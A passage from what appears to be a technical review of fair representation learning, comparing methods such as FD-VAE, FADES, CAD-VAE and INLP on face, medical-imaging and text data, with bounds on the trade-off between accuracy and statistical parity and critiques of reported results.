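Another response is to give information about both Y and S its own part of the representation. FD-VAE (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2020, in *README*) does this with Z_R, alongside Z_Y for the target and Z_S for the sensitive attribute. Park, Hwang and colleagues added this part because FFVAE deleted too much information. On CelebA, with gender as S and "Attractive" as the label, FFVAE's sensitive part predicted the label with 67.4% accuracy, while the part it kept predicted the label with only 62.7% accuracy. The kept part still predicted gender with 69.1% accuracy.

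FD-VAE trains classifiers to make Z_Y predictive of Y and Z_S predictive of S, and adversaries to reduce information about S in Z_Y and about Y in Z_S. No loss acts on Z_R alone. Information that predicts both attributes would be penalised in Z_Y and Z_S, so it should end up in Z_R.

FADES, which Jang and Wang, in *FADES*, presented in 2024, and CAD-VAE build on this idea and add a fourth part, Z_X, for irrelevant features such as the background. Both predict Y from Z_Y and Z_R together, and S from Z_S and Z_R together. FADES adds this penalty to the usual autoencoder loss:

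½ · [ I(Ŝ; Y | Z_R) + I(Ŷ; S | Z_R) ],

where Ŷ and Ŝ are the predictions. I(A; B | C) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much A reveals about B to someone who already knows C. The penalty is zero when Z_R accounts for all of the dependence between Y and S. A further penalty keeps the parts independent of one another.

Storing all of Y and S in Z_R would satisfy this condition trivially. To prevent this, FADES also rewards Z_R for leaving both attributes uncertain, with a weight β. In a test on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, accuracy and fairness both improved as β rose to 0.5, but fairness worsened again at higher values. Jang and Wang suspect that a larger β pushed the shared information back into Z_Y and Z_S.

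Ma and colleagues consider the FADES estimate unstable because it depends on grouping each small batch of images by label. CAD-VAE instead trains one classifier to predict S from Z_Y alone and another to predict Y from Z_S alone. The encoder then learns to make both as uncertain as possible, by minimising

−[ H(Ŷ | Z_S) + H(Ŝ | Z_Y) ],

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A second loss encourages Z_R to hold only the shared information, so that predicting Y still requires Z_Y.

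The method is meant to make the predictions independent given Z_R, but Z_R does not appear in the first formula. Ma and colleagues justify this by noting that the simpler expression is a lower bound on the one they want to minimise. However, reducing a lower bound need not reduce the quantity it bounds. In practice, this loss pushes Z_Y to contain no information about S, as adversarial methods do, so the accuracy floor applies to Z_Y in full.

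### What the shared part achieved

Both Jang and Wang, and Ma and colleagues, pass only Z_Y to the downstream classifier. The table gives CelebA results from the 2025 version of the CAD-VAE paper, with gender as S. The odds gap is the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. GVAE is an older method that uses adversaries to stop information from leaking between parts of the representation.

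| Method | Smiling: accuracy | Smiling: odds gap | Smiling: parity gap | Blond: accuracy | Blond: odds gap | Blond: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFVAE | 89.2% | 0.076 | 0.072 | 92.6% | 0.301 | 0.201 |
| GVAE | 91.9% | 0.047 | 0.131 | 94.0% | 0.484 | 0.247 |
| FADES | 91.8% | 0.034 | 0.135 | 93.0% | 0.118 | 0.153 |
| CAD-VAE | 92.3% | 0.021 | 0.112 | 93.9% | 0.105 | 0.137 |

The methods with a shared part have much smaller odds gaps than GVAE at similar accuracy, especially for blond hair. This is a real improvement, because equalised odds does not conflict with accuracy when the image shows the label clearly. However, FFVAE has a smaller parity gap for smiling than both.

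Given the base rates for blond hair (24% of women and 2% of men), exact parity would cap accuracy at about 91%. A classifier with 93.9% accuracy must therefore have a parity gap of at least 0.07, and CAD-VAE's gap is about twice that. On "Attractive", FADES had a parity gap of 0.35 and an odds gap of 0.31, with 76% accuracy.

The 2026 version of the paper reports better results for CAD-VAE on smiling, with 93.9% accuracy and a parity gap of 0.065. The rivals' numbers are unchanged, and so is CAD-VAE's odds gap, to three decimal places. The new parity gap is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. When the odds gap is small, the parity gap is close to δ · (TPR − FPR), as shown in the first section. About half the faces in CelebA are smiling, so 93.9% accuracy means TPR − FPR is about 0.88, and the new figures imply a δ of at most 0.10. The figures for FADES on the same task imply a δ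 of at least 0.12. The 2025 figures for CAD-VAE are consistent with those for FADES, so they are safer to use.

Only one of these experiments varied the strength of the correlation. The researchers gave each handwritten digit its own colour in 70% of the training images, and then in 95%, and tested on images with random colours. With the stronger correlation, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 86.7% for CAD-VAE, from 97.3% to 78.2% for FADES, and from 95.2% to 74.4% for FFVAE. The accuracy floor explains none of this, because digit and colour are uncorrelated in the test images. CAD-VAE lost the least accuracy, but the stronger correlation still harmed it, as it did the methods in the CI-MNIST benchmark.

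Jang and Wang also tested how well each method preserved an image's digit and colour. They trained on the 70% version, rebuilt unbiased test images from the representation, and used separate classifiers to read both properties. FADES preserved the digit in 93.5% of images and the colour in 95.3%, compared with 77.4% and 91.2% for FFVAE. These results show that the shared part helps an encoder store correlated properties accurately. But the reconstructions use the full representation, so they don't show how much survives once the owner deletes the sensitive part.

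Fair results can also come with a loss of useful information. With wavy hair as the label and gender as S, FD-VAE reduced the gap in true-positive rates from 47 points for an ordinary autoencoder to 13. But the gap narrowed because the classifier got much worse for women. It recognised 17% of the women with wavy hair, down from 53%, and 4% of the men, down from 6%. On UTKFace, with a gap of 0.6 between age and gender built into the training set, FD-VAE predicted age group with 54.1% accuracy on balanced test images, where guessing gives 50%.

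### Does the shared part remove the trade-off?

The shared part does remove a conflict in training. Under FFVAE's objective, the encoder can satisfy the reconstruction term, the prediction of S and the independence penalty together only if Z_rest distorts the correlated properties. With a shared part, the encoder can keep Z_Y and Z_S independent and still store both attributes exactly. Jang and Wang argue that this makes training more stable.

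Separating the representation still leaves the user with a choice. The split of 8,000 images with δ = 0.6 is equivalent to a mixture of 4,800 images in which S determines Y and 3,200 in which they are independent. An encoder that can read both attributes can reproduce this mixture by picking 4,800 images at random from the two large cells. It stores the attributes of these images in Z_R and fills their Z_Y and Z_S with coin flips. For the other 3,200 images, it marks Z_R as empty and stores Y in Z_Y and S in Z_S. The parts then satisfy every condition, since Z_Y is independent of S, and Y and S are independent given Z_R.

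A user who receives only Z_Y reads the label correctly in the 3,200 images and guesses it in the other 4,800, getting half of those right. That gives 5,600 correct answers, or 70%, which equals the ceiling of 1 − δ/2. A user who receives both Z_Y and Z_R has 100% accuracy and a parity gap of 0.6. The bound applies to whatever the user receives, so no way of dividing the representation can avoid it.

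Park and colleagues tested the same choice on CelebA, with "Attractive" as the label and gender as S. They gave the classifier Z_Y alone, Z_Y and Z_R together, or both after an extra layer had learned to remove gender from Z_R.

| Classifier receives | Accuracy | Gap in true-positive rates | Odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z_Y | 60.3% | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| Z_Y and Z_R | 67.1% | 0.198 | 0.208 |
| Z_Y and Z_R with gender removed | 64.1% | 0.013 | 0.049 |

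Adding the shared part raised accuracy by 6.8 points and made the odds gap ten times as large. Removing gender from the shared part kept a little over half of the accuracy gain and most of the fairness. The extra layer helps, but it still has to hide S in data that also predict Y, which is the original problem on a smaller part of Z.

Keeping the overlap in one place may still help an owner. The same encoder can serve one user who must have equal selection rates and another who needs the most accurate prediction, and the owner can inspect what they would be sharing. When Jang and Wang replaced both Z_S and Z_R in a photograph with those of another person, the decoder added make-up to women and moustaches to men. It did not do this when they replaced Z_S alone, so the shared part, Z_R, had apparently stored these features.

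But how much ends up in Z_R depends on the weights in the loss as well as on the data, so the owner who sets these weights decides how much of the overlap counts as sensitive. In CAD-VAE, raising the weight on either of its two new losses beyond a certain point continued to reduce the odds gap but lowered accuracy.

The data cannot determine whether a model should use the information in Z_R. If the earlier examples of age and Alzheimer's disease and of race and skin cancer had the same joint distribution of records, labels and groups, FADES or CAD-VAE would put the same information in Z_R for both, but a doctor would want to use it for Alzheimer's disease and discard it for skin cancer. Funke and colleagues state the same limitation for their conditional method, which requires the owner to know in advance which correlations a model should not use.

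## When does removing sensitive information help on new data?

Suppose a training set has two groups of equal size and δ = 0.8, so 90% of group 0 and 10% of group 1 have the positive label. The table compares three models on two test sets, one with the same correlation between group and label as the training data and a balanced one where half of each group has the positive label. The first model predicts the label from the group alone. The second uses only a noisy feature that matches the label 80% of the time in each of the four combinations of group and label. The third outputs the altered copy of the label from the section on theory, which carries no information about the group on the training data.

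| Model | Accuracy on a test set with δ = 0.8 | Accuracy on a balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the group | 90% | 50% |
| Ignores the group | 80% | 80% |
| Hides the group completely | 60% | 78% |

The model that uses only the group ranks first on one test set and last on the other. Ordinary training would favour this model, because the group predicts the target more accurately than the noisy clue does in the training data.

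If the test sets differ only in how common each cell is, a fixed model's accuracy is

accuracy = (1 + δ)/2 · A_common + (1 − δ)/2 · A_rare,

where A_common is its average accuracy in the two large cells and A_rare its average accuracy in the two small ones. The first model has 100% and 0%, the second has 80% and 80%, and they tie at δ = 0.6. A researcher who reports both numbers lets readers work out the ranking at any correlation. Accuracy on a correlated test set alone can be very misleading. The ordinary convolutional network that was 56% accurate on balanced CI-MNIST images, after training at δ = 0.98, would score about 99% on images with the training correlation.

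In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about debiasing to researchers' different aims. Some want equal rates across groups and accept a loss of accuracy. Some want the best accuracy for each group on data like the training data, and others want it on data without the training data's bias. Fair representation learning began with the first aim, and researchers later applied it to the other two.

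Jones and Glocker use the earlier distinction between fair and unfair causes to choose a test set. They consider the fairest model to be the one that predicts best on a dataset, possibly hypothetical, without the unfair causes. By this rule, the test set should keep the correlation between age and Alzheimer's disease, but it should be balanced for the skin clinic with unequal access.

### Why hiding S does not help on similar data

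Jones and colleagues start from the earlier definition of unbiased data, in which the group features X_S say nothing more about Y once the disease features X_D are known. They then define two properties, using I for mutual information. Hiding S is effective if ordinary training would have encoded S and the fair representation does not:

I(S; Z_ordinary) > I(S; Z_fair) = 0 on the training data.

It is harmless if the fair representation keeps everything the input reveals about the label:

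I(Y; Z_fair) = I(Y; X_D, X_S) on the test data.

The argument has three steps:

1. On unbiased training data, X_S does not help to predict Y, so ordinary training ignores it. There is then nothing to remove, so hiding S can be effective only if the training data are biased.
2. A representation that is independent of S must depend on X_D alone. If the test data are biased, X_S contains information about Y that this representation lacks, so hiding S can be harmless only if the test data are unbiased.
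3. If the training and test data come from the same distribution, they are both biased or both unbiased, so hiding S cannot be both effective and harmless.

Step 1 assumes that ordinary training keeps exactly the features that help to predict Y, as it might with unlimited data. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, found some support for this. They froze disease classifiers and retrained the last layer to predict the group. When the training labels were biased, classifiers encoded more about the group on datasets where the images revealed more about it. With clean labels, they found no significant association. But on CI-MNIST, a probe predicted background colour with 91% accuracy from an ordinary network trained on data where colour was uncorrelated with the target. Jones and colleagues accept that the assumption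 can fail if a model has too little data or training, and that hiding S might then help by ruling out some bad solutions.

Step 2 is too strong, because an encoder can use X_S to cancel the group out of other features. Suppose ill patients' scans show a dark spot in one group and a light spot in the other, healthy patients' scans show the reverse, and the disease is equally common in both groups. An encoder that reads both the spot and the group can output "ill" or "healthy", which is independent of the group and loses no information about the disease. If an ordinary network stores the spot and the group separately, hiding the group is effective and harmless, even on similar test data.

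The encoder computes the representation Z from the input X, so Z cannot contain more information about the target Y than X does. Hiding the sensitive attribute S therefore cannot raise the best achievable accuracy when training data is unlimited and the test data comes from the same distribution.

In practice, a method can also lose much more accuracy than necessary. In *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022) drew a label Y and an attribute D as independent coin flips. Their encoder's input had three features: Y plus noise, 2Y + 2D plus noise, and D plus noise. Subtracting twice the third feature from the second cancels D, and the result and the first feature together predict Y with about 75% accuracy. At the strongest penalty, their encoder hid D completely, but accuracy on Y was only 54.2%. They attribute this to a strong correlation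 between Y and D, but the two are independent in their equations. The method, or the small training set of 800 records, must have caused most of the loss.

### The medical experiments

Jones and colleagues tested the argument on five datasets of chest X-rays, skin lesion images and retinal photographs. Several datasets record more than one sensitive attribute, which gave eleven pairs of dataset and attribute. They compared ordinary training with an adversarial method and with CFAIR, which requires independence only among people with the same label. Using four versions of each dataset and five random seeds, they completed 660 training runs.

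The original datasets were treated as unbiased. The other three versions altered the training data for half of the positive cases in one group. If that group starts with a base rate of p, these changes give the values in the last column of the table.

| Type of bias | Change to half of the group's positive cases | Group's recorded base rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Blur the image | p |
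| Prevalence | Remove the case | p/(2 − p) |
| Annotation | Relabel the case as negative | p/2 |

On the original data, with training and test sets from the same source, the adversarial method was never clearly better than ordinary training for either group in any of the eleven pairs. It did worst where the images revealed little about the group. This fits the theory, but the theory predicts the clearest loss when the training and test sets share a strong bias, and Jones and colleagues didn't test that case. They always used unbiased data to test the models trained on biased data.

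On those unbiased tests, hiding S helped only when the bias was in presentation and the group was easy to identify from the images. The group with the blurred images benefited. Under prevalence or annotation bias, hiding S helped little and often lowered accuracy.

The result for prevalence matters most here because a controlled-correlation split creates this kind of bias. One likely reason for the result is the conflict described in the theory section, where features that predict the label also reveal the group when base rates differ. Blurring doesn't change base rates, so it creates no such conflict. However, CFAIR's condition avoids the conflict and its results followed the same pattern, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

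The bias was also mild. If both groups start with the same base rate, removing half of one group's positive cases creates a gap of at most 0.17 between their base rates. This is less than the smallest nonzero δ in Correlated MPI3D. Such a small gap may have done little harm to ordinary training, leaving little for a debiasing method to repair. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about splits with δ = 0.8.

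### Why subgroup separability matters

The adversarial method's advantage over ordinary training, averaged over the three types of bias, rose significantly with subgroup separability, measured by the AUC for predicting the group from the image.

The earlier study by Jones and colleagues suggests why. They relabelled 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative, trained ordinary classifiers and tested them on clean labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly for any of the five pairs with an AUC below 0.9. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

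In one example, 60% of patients with a particular scan have the disease. If the scan reveals that a patient belongs to the mislabelled group, the model learns a probability of 0.75 × 60% = 45% and predicts "healthy". If the scan doesn't reveal the group, and the groups are equally large, the model learns the average of 60% and 45%, or 52.5%, and predicts "ill". Removing group information that the scan reveals could therefore help patients in the mislabelled group. If the scan doesn't reveal the group, a penalty has nothing useful to remove, so it can't help and may make predictions worse.

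With enough mislabelling, the average would also fall below 50%. Both groups would suffer equally, so a measure that compares groups would show no problem.

However, the effect of separability is hard to distinguish from that of dataset size in these experiments. All six pairs with an AUC above 0.9 come from two chest X-ray collections, which have 222,793 and 370,955 images in the versions used by the medical imaging benchmark *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022). The other five pairs come from datasets with between 420 and 16,012 images. Debiasing methods may simply need more data. *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (2021) reports that one method's bias score rose from 0.040 to 0.232 when the method was trained on a reduced version of the same dataset. Jones and colleagues also used the same adversary weight for every dataset,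 and a weight that suits a large X-ray collection may be too strong for 420 retinal photographs.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, extended the work on mislabelling to about 192,000 mammograms. They trained a network to recognise dense breast tissue and grouped the images by the scanner's manufacturer, which a classifier could identify perfectly. For comparison, they divided the images at random into three indistinguishable groups. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories as not dense.

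They then set the model's decision threshold to flag 10% of the negative validation images, using either clean or biased labels. The table gives the mislabelled group's true-positive rate on clean test labels.

| Mislabelled group | Share of images | No mislabelling | Clean validation labels | Biased validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random group | 33% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |
| Fujifilm | 3% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
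| GE | 8% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |

Mislabelling a small manufacturer's images harmed mainly that manufacturer's patients, as the 2023 theory predicts. The harm was the same in all three random groups and almost disappeared with clean validation labels. The result for Hologic shows that biased validation data can do more damage than biased training data. The model still classified most of the mislabelled images as dense, but these correct answers counted as false alarms in the validation set, so the threshold rose until the model missed almost half of the dense cases.

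Stanley and colleagues did not test any method that hides the group. Their result is still relevant, because a researcher who tunes a debiasing method on biased validation data could make the same mistake.

### Coloured digits and CIFAR-S

Jones and colleagues wanted to explain why earlier researchers had reached opposite conclusions about hiding S. *Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018), the source of the adversarial method in the medical experiments, reported clear successes. Each handwritten digit had its own average colour in the training images and a random colour in the test images. The method did about as well as a network trained and tested on grey images, where colour could not be a shortcut.

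Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, using a dataset they called CIFAR-10S, or CIFAR-S. It has 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. For five kinds, 95% of the training images are in colour and 5% are grey; the shares are reversed for the other five. The test set contains every photograph in both colour and grey.

| Method on CIFAR-S | Average accuracy |
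|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5% |
| Showing rare combinations more often | 89.1% |
| Adversary, confusion loss | 83.8% |
| Adversary, reversed gradient | 84.1% |
| Separate classifier for colour and grey images, with scores added | 92.0% |

The best method uses the sensitive attribute in training instead of removing it. The two kinds of image share an encoder but have separate classifiers, so neither classifier can use colour as a clue to the object.

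Both test sets are unbiased, so by Jones and colleagues' argument, hiding S could help in both cases, but this doesn't explain why it helped in only one. Separability doesn't explain it either, since a simple classifier could tell colour from grey with 99% accuracy from the features of an ordinary network. The type of bias also doesn't explain it. Turning a photograph grey is a presentation difference because it changes how the object looks, and presentation was the only type of bias for which hiding S helped on medical images.

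The benefit probably depends partly on how much the shortcut hurt accuracy to begin with. In Kim and colleagues' training data, a digit's colour almost determines which digit it is. In CIFAR-S, knowing that an image is in colour only narrows the choice to five likely objects, so a guess from colour alone is right 19% of the time. A network trained only on grey images classified the colour test images with 93.0% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the network trained on CIFAR-S. A debiasing method could therefore gain only about four points, and adversarial training lowered accuracy by more than that.

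Whether removal helps also depends on how closely the sensitive attribute is tied to useful features. Wang and colleagues trained a network only on colour images, so colour could not be a clue to anything. A simple classifier could still use the network's features to tell colour images from grey ones with 82% accuracy. Features useful for recognising objects therefore also reveal colour, and an encoder that has to hide colour may have to damage them. After adversarial training, a classifier could still predict colour with 78.2% accuracy, so the method had reduced target accuracy without hiding colour.

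The same confusion loss that failed on CIFAR-S worked for Kim and colleagues on photographs of cats and dogs. They trained on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested on dark dogs and bright cats. Ordinary training reached 75.0% accuracy, the confusion loss 85.3% and their own method 90.3%. The CIFAR-S networks started from scratch, but these had already trained on a large general collection of photographs, which may have made it easier for them to rely on shape instead of brightness.

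The cats and dogs results also show that the method cannot have succeeded by hiding S completely. Every dog in the training set was bright and every cat dark, so δ was 1, and a representation that contained no information about brightness on those images would also have contained none about species. But the network classified 96.4% of the ordinary test images correctly, so its features must have separated the bright dogs from the dark cats. The penalty probably helped by discouraging the network from relying on brightness, the easiest clue.

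The gains on faces were smaller. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because age and gender are not fully independent, so removing one also removes some useful information about the other.

### Why ordinary training often wins in medical benchmarks

MEDFAIR compares ordinary training with ten other methods on ten medical datasets, using more than 7,000 trained models. Five of the methods are designed to hide S, including LAFTR, CFAIR and the method by Kim and colleagues. Zong and colleagues measured the overall AUC, the AUC of the worst-off group and the gap between groups. No method was significantly better than ordinary training on any of these measures.

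The argument about similar data implies this for the main tests, because Zong and colleagues split each dataset at random. Any bias in the training set is therefore also in the test set, where it helps an ordinary model.

They also trained models on one hospital's X-rays and tested them on another's, and again no method beat ordinary training. Hiding S won't necessarily help at a new hospital, because its data can be biased too. The second hospital has its own referral habits and labelling errors, and some of the first hospital's correlations may hold there too.

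The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the methods are equally good. Four of the ten datasets have fewer than 500 scans, so their results are noisy. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over training and does not use S, ranked first for overall and worst-group AUC, but its lead was not significant.

In a study by Zong and colleagues, the rule for choosing among trained models mattered more than the choice of debiasing method. They trained ordinary networks with many settings and picked one by its overall AUC or by the AUC of its worst-off group, considering only models that no other model beat for every group. The second rule significantly improved the worst-off group's results without a significant loss overall. A debiasing method tuned by the second rule could therefore seem to beat ordinary training tuned by the first, even if the method itself had no effect.

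### Equality by making everyone worse off

Replacing a model that is 90% accurate for one group and 80% for another with one that is 75% accurate for both removes the gap but makes accuracy worse for everyone. Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that it follows from how developers use fairness measures. A measure requires the groups to have equal rates but doesn't set how high those rates should be, and the most accurate model that satisfies it often lowers the better-off group's results.

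In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) compared existing fairness methods with matching ordinary networks on 13 CelebA labels, with gender as S. The methods improved fairness measures based on error rates but lowered accuracy for both men and women. These included the separate-classifier method that performed best on CIFAR-S, although Wang and colleagues had reported success with it on CelebA.

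Zietlow and colleagues attribute this to the capacity of modern networks. A large image network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so its training error is close to zero in every group and a penalty on the difference between groups has almost nothing to reduce. The gap on new images comes from differences in how well the network generalises to each group. A method that uses only the training images can't measure that gap, but it can still shrink it by making the network less accurate, because a classifier that guesses at random has equal error rates across groups. The argument doesn't apply to statistical parity, which even a perfect classifier can violate.

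Zietlow and colleagues found a way to help the worst-off group. They generated new training images by blending similar real ones, and added the most for whichever group was doing worst on separate data. With groups defined by both gender and label, accuracy in the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. In a smaller test with groups defined by gender alone, the model improved for both groups, and the worst group's accuracy rose slightly, but the gap in true-positive rates grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points. Judging by the gap alone would have meant rejecting this model, so they recommend judging a model by the error rate of its worst-off group.

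In their 2026 benchmark, Tan and colleagues tried to avoid levelling down by preferring settings that helped both groups on validation data. On the test data, both groups did worse than with ordinary training in 39 of 90 combinations of method and dataset, although many of the differences were under a point. One of the larger losses was on CelebA, where MCDP reduced the parity gap, but accuracy in the worse-off group fell from 83.8% to 77.1% and the accuracy gap between men and women grew from 6.8 to 7.5 points. RandAugment, which ignores S, was the only method that helped both groups on all seven datasets.

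Perfectly hiding S can have the same effect by design when the label is correlated with S. In the earlier split of 8,000 images, an encoder at the accuracy ceiling equalized the rates of positive predictions but made results worse for both groups. Zong and colleagues suggest that whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on the use. When patients compete for a limited number of intensive care beds, giving more beds to one group leaves fewer for another, so equality between groups matters. For diagnosis, which is not scarce in this way, they would prefer the model that does best for its worst-off group, even if the gap between groups is larger.

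## Do the findings hold for faces and text?

The researchers sampled the Correlated MPI3D photographs so that size and background colour were independent of object colour. Nobody can guarantee such independence for faces or sentences. The main finding, that the labels most closely tied to the hidden attribute lose the most accuracy, still holds. Predictions of other attributes mostly stay accurate for faces, as they did for the MPI3D photographs, but sometimes get worse in language models.

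### A face encoder trained to hide gender

Shen and colleagues trained a face encoder on 3.1 million photographs of 8,631 people from the VGGFace2 dataset, with gender as S. The main loss, ArcFace, trains the encoder to place photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart. The MMD penalty from their MPI3D experiment brings the distributions of Z for men and women closer together.

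They then tested the encoder on 25,000 photographs of 500 other people. A seven-layer network predicted gender with 97.0% balanced accuracy from an encoder trained without the penalty and 74.5% from one trained with it. Two weaker probes, logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier, scored only 52.6% and 64.3% on the penalised encoder, while a support vector machine reached 75.7%. That last score implies that the distance α between the groups is at least 0.51. An auditor who used only logistic regression would have estimated it at about 0.05.

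The penalty also made the encoder worse at recognising people. In the identification test, a program compared one photograph with about 25,000 others, only one of which showed the same person. The correct photograph came first in 49.9% of searches without the penalty and 34.3% with it, and was among the first thousand in 92.8% without it and 85.4% with it. In a separate test, the program decided whether two photographs showed the same person. At a threshold that wrongly accepts one non-matching pair in 1,000, it recognised 94.4% of the matching pairs without the penalty and 86.8% with it. The published figures for stricter thresholds, down to one pair in 100,000, are unreliable because the test has only 3,000 non-matching pairs.

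Some of this loss was unavoidable. Each person in the data has one gender label, so anyone who can identify the person also knows the gender. An encoder could hide gender completely by giving each man the same code as one woman, but a search could then only narrow a face down to two people. Identity is an extreme case of a correlated label, so the fall in recognition does not conflict with the small losses on unrelated attributes in MPI3D.

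### Which facial attributes lost accuracy?

VGGFace2 has no labels for features such as beards or glasses, so Shen and colleagues applied the same encoders to CelebA and trained probes to predict its attributes. The table shows the ten attributes that the probes predicted best, ordered by the difference in base rate between men and women.

| CelebA attribute | Base-rate gap | Balanced accuracy, no penalty | Balanced accuracy, gender penalty | Change (points) | Parity gap, no penalty | Parity gap, gender penalty |
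|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 0.05 | 95.3% | 94.3% | −1.0 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Wearing hat | 0.06 | 87.5% | 89.3% | +1.8 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Grey hair | 0.07 | 92.5% | 92.6% | +0.1 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Moustache | 0.10 | 90.5% | 90.1% | −0.4 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.10 | 91.6% | 94.0% | +2.4 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Sideburns | 0.14 | 92.1% | 90.6% | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Goatee | 0.15 | 91.9% | 90.6% | −1.3 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
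| Blond hair | 0.22 | 91.8% | 91.2% | −0.6 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Five o'clock shadow | 0.27 | 88.3% | 86.7% | −1.6 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Wearing lipstick | 0.80 | 89.9% | 78.8% | −11.1 | 0.89 | 0.51 |

Lipstick has by far the largest base-rate gap and accuracy loss. The rank correlation between the gap and the loss is 0.67 across all ten attributes. Without lipstick it is 0.55, which could easily arise by chance with nine attributes.

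Dividing the labels by how exclusively they belong to one gender fits the small changes better. The seven that belong almost entirely to one gender (lipstick, blond hair, baldness and the four kinds of facial hair) all lost accuracy, while hats, glasses and grey hair, which are less exclusive, all gained a little. Baldness has a small base-rate gap only because it is rare. Guessing "bald" for every man still gives a balanced accuracy of about 80%, and an encoder that conceals gender removes this clue.

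The same calculation explains most of the result for lipstick. About 81% of the women in CelebA wear it and 1% of the men, so guessing "lipstick" for every woman and no man has a balanced accuracy of about 89%. The probe without the penalty scored 89.9%, so it may have used little besides gender. The theoretical floor accounts for only a small part of the loss in accuracy. An encoder that detected lipstick perfectly could lower the parity gap from 0.80 to 0.51 by marking another 29% of the men as wearing it, and still have a balanced accuracy of about 88%. The penalised encoder scored nine points lower than that.

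Without the penalty, the parity gap in the predictions was larger than the gap in the labels for every attribute, and more than twice as large for facial hair. With the penalty, most gaps shrank to roughly the size of the gap in the labels. The penalty therefore mostly removed an exaggeration of real differences, but it did not produce statistical parity. A user could still guess gender from the lipstick prediction alone with about 76% balanced accuracy. The gap in true-positive rates for moustaches did not improve either, staying at 0.48.

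### Neckties and smiles at a chosen correlation

These results come from attributes that differ in many ways besides their link to gender. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) kept the attributes fixed and varied the correlation between them (φ). They used wearing a necktie as the sensitive attribute, because neckties can stand in for gender, and smiling as the label. They discarded CelebA images until φ reached the value they wanted, and repeated the experiment with hats.

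At each φ, they fine-tuned a pre-trained image network to detect smiles. They then applied five debiasing methods, using separate images with the same correlation, and tested the results on images where neckties and smiles were uncorrelated. One method only adjusts the decision thresholds, two fine-tune the network against an adversary, and the other two, A-ClArC and RR-ClArC, find the direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the necktie and suppress it.

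The odds gap grew with φ for every method, although most had a smaller gap than the network without debiasing. One of the adversarial methods, ZhangAL, had the smallest. Accuracy moved in different directions:

- Adjusting the thresholds cost more accuracy as the correlation rose.
- Both ClArC methods lowered accuracy.
- ZhangAL's accuracy rose with φ.

The rise is surprising because a stronger correlation in training should only mislead a network on uncorrelated test images, as it did on CI-MNIST. Sztukiewicz and colleagues do not explain it. Undersampling also changes which images remain at each φ, which could have affected the result.

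They also produced saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a decision. In the original network, the necktie area contributed to decisions about smiling. Adjusting the thresholds left the maps unchanged, so threshold adjustment can make decisions fairer without making the network rely less on the necktie. The ClArC methods made the network rely less on the necktie and more on the face, even though their training includes no fairness objective. A necktie occupies one small region, so this test would be much harder to run for gender, which affects the whole face. The study tested only one label, so it doesn't show whether reducing the necktie's influence harmed the detection of anything else.

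### How linear removal works in text

A language model represents a text as a vector z of several hundred numbers or more. A linear classifier for S multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the score w·z. Geometrically, the score measures how far z lies in the direction w. If w has length 1, subtracting that component,

z′ = z − (w·z) w,

moves every text onto the surface where the score is zero. The classifier then gives every text the same answer.

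Other directions may still reveal S. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore train a new classifier on the projected vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing. This method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works on a finished model without retraining the encoder. But it hides S only from linear classifiers. After 35 rounds on a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy on gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

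Linear removal can damage a correlated label even if the model stores the two properties in perpendicular directions. Suppose that

z = Y·u + S·v + noise,

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1, and Y and S are each +1 or −1, half of the time each. Let them agree more often than not, with a base-rate gap of δ. The group with S = +1 then contains more texts with Y = +1, so the averages of the two groups differ along v + δu instead of along v. Removing that direction also removes part of u. Apart from noise and a constant factor, the plane that contains u and v then holds only one number,

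Y − δS.

At δ = 0.6, this number is ±0.4 for the 80% of texts in which Y and S agree, and ±1.6 for the rest. Its average is zero for both values of S, as intended. But the texts in which Y and S agree now lie much closer to the boundary between positive and negative, so noise causes more errors on them.

The example also shows that a "linearly hidden" attribute can still be predictable. If the noise is small, the sign of Y − δS still equals Y for every text, and guessing S from that sign is right 80% of the time. The projection equalises the groups' averages, which is a much weaker condition than independence. A classifier can therefore predict the label after linear removal more accurately than Zhao and Gordon's bound would allow for a representation independent of S.

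### Sentiment and dialect

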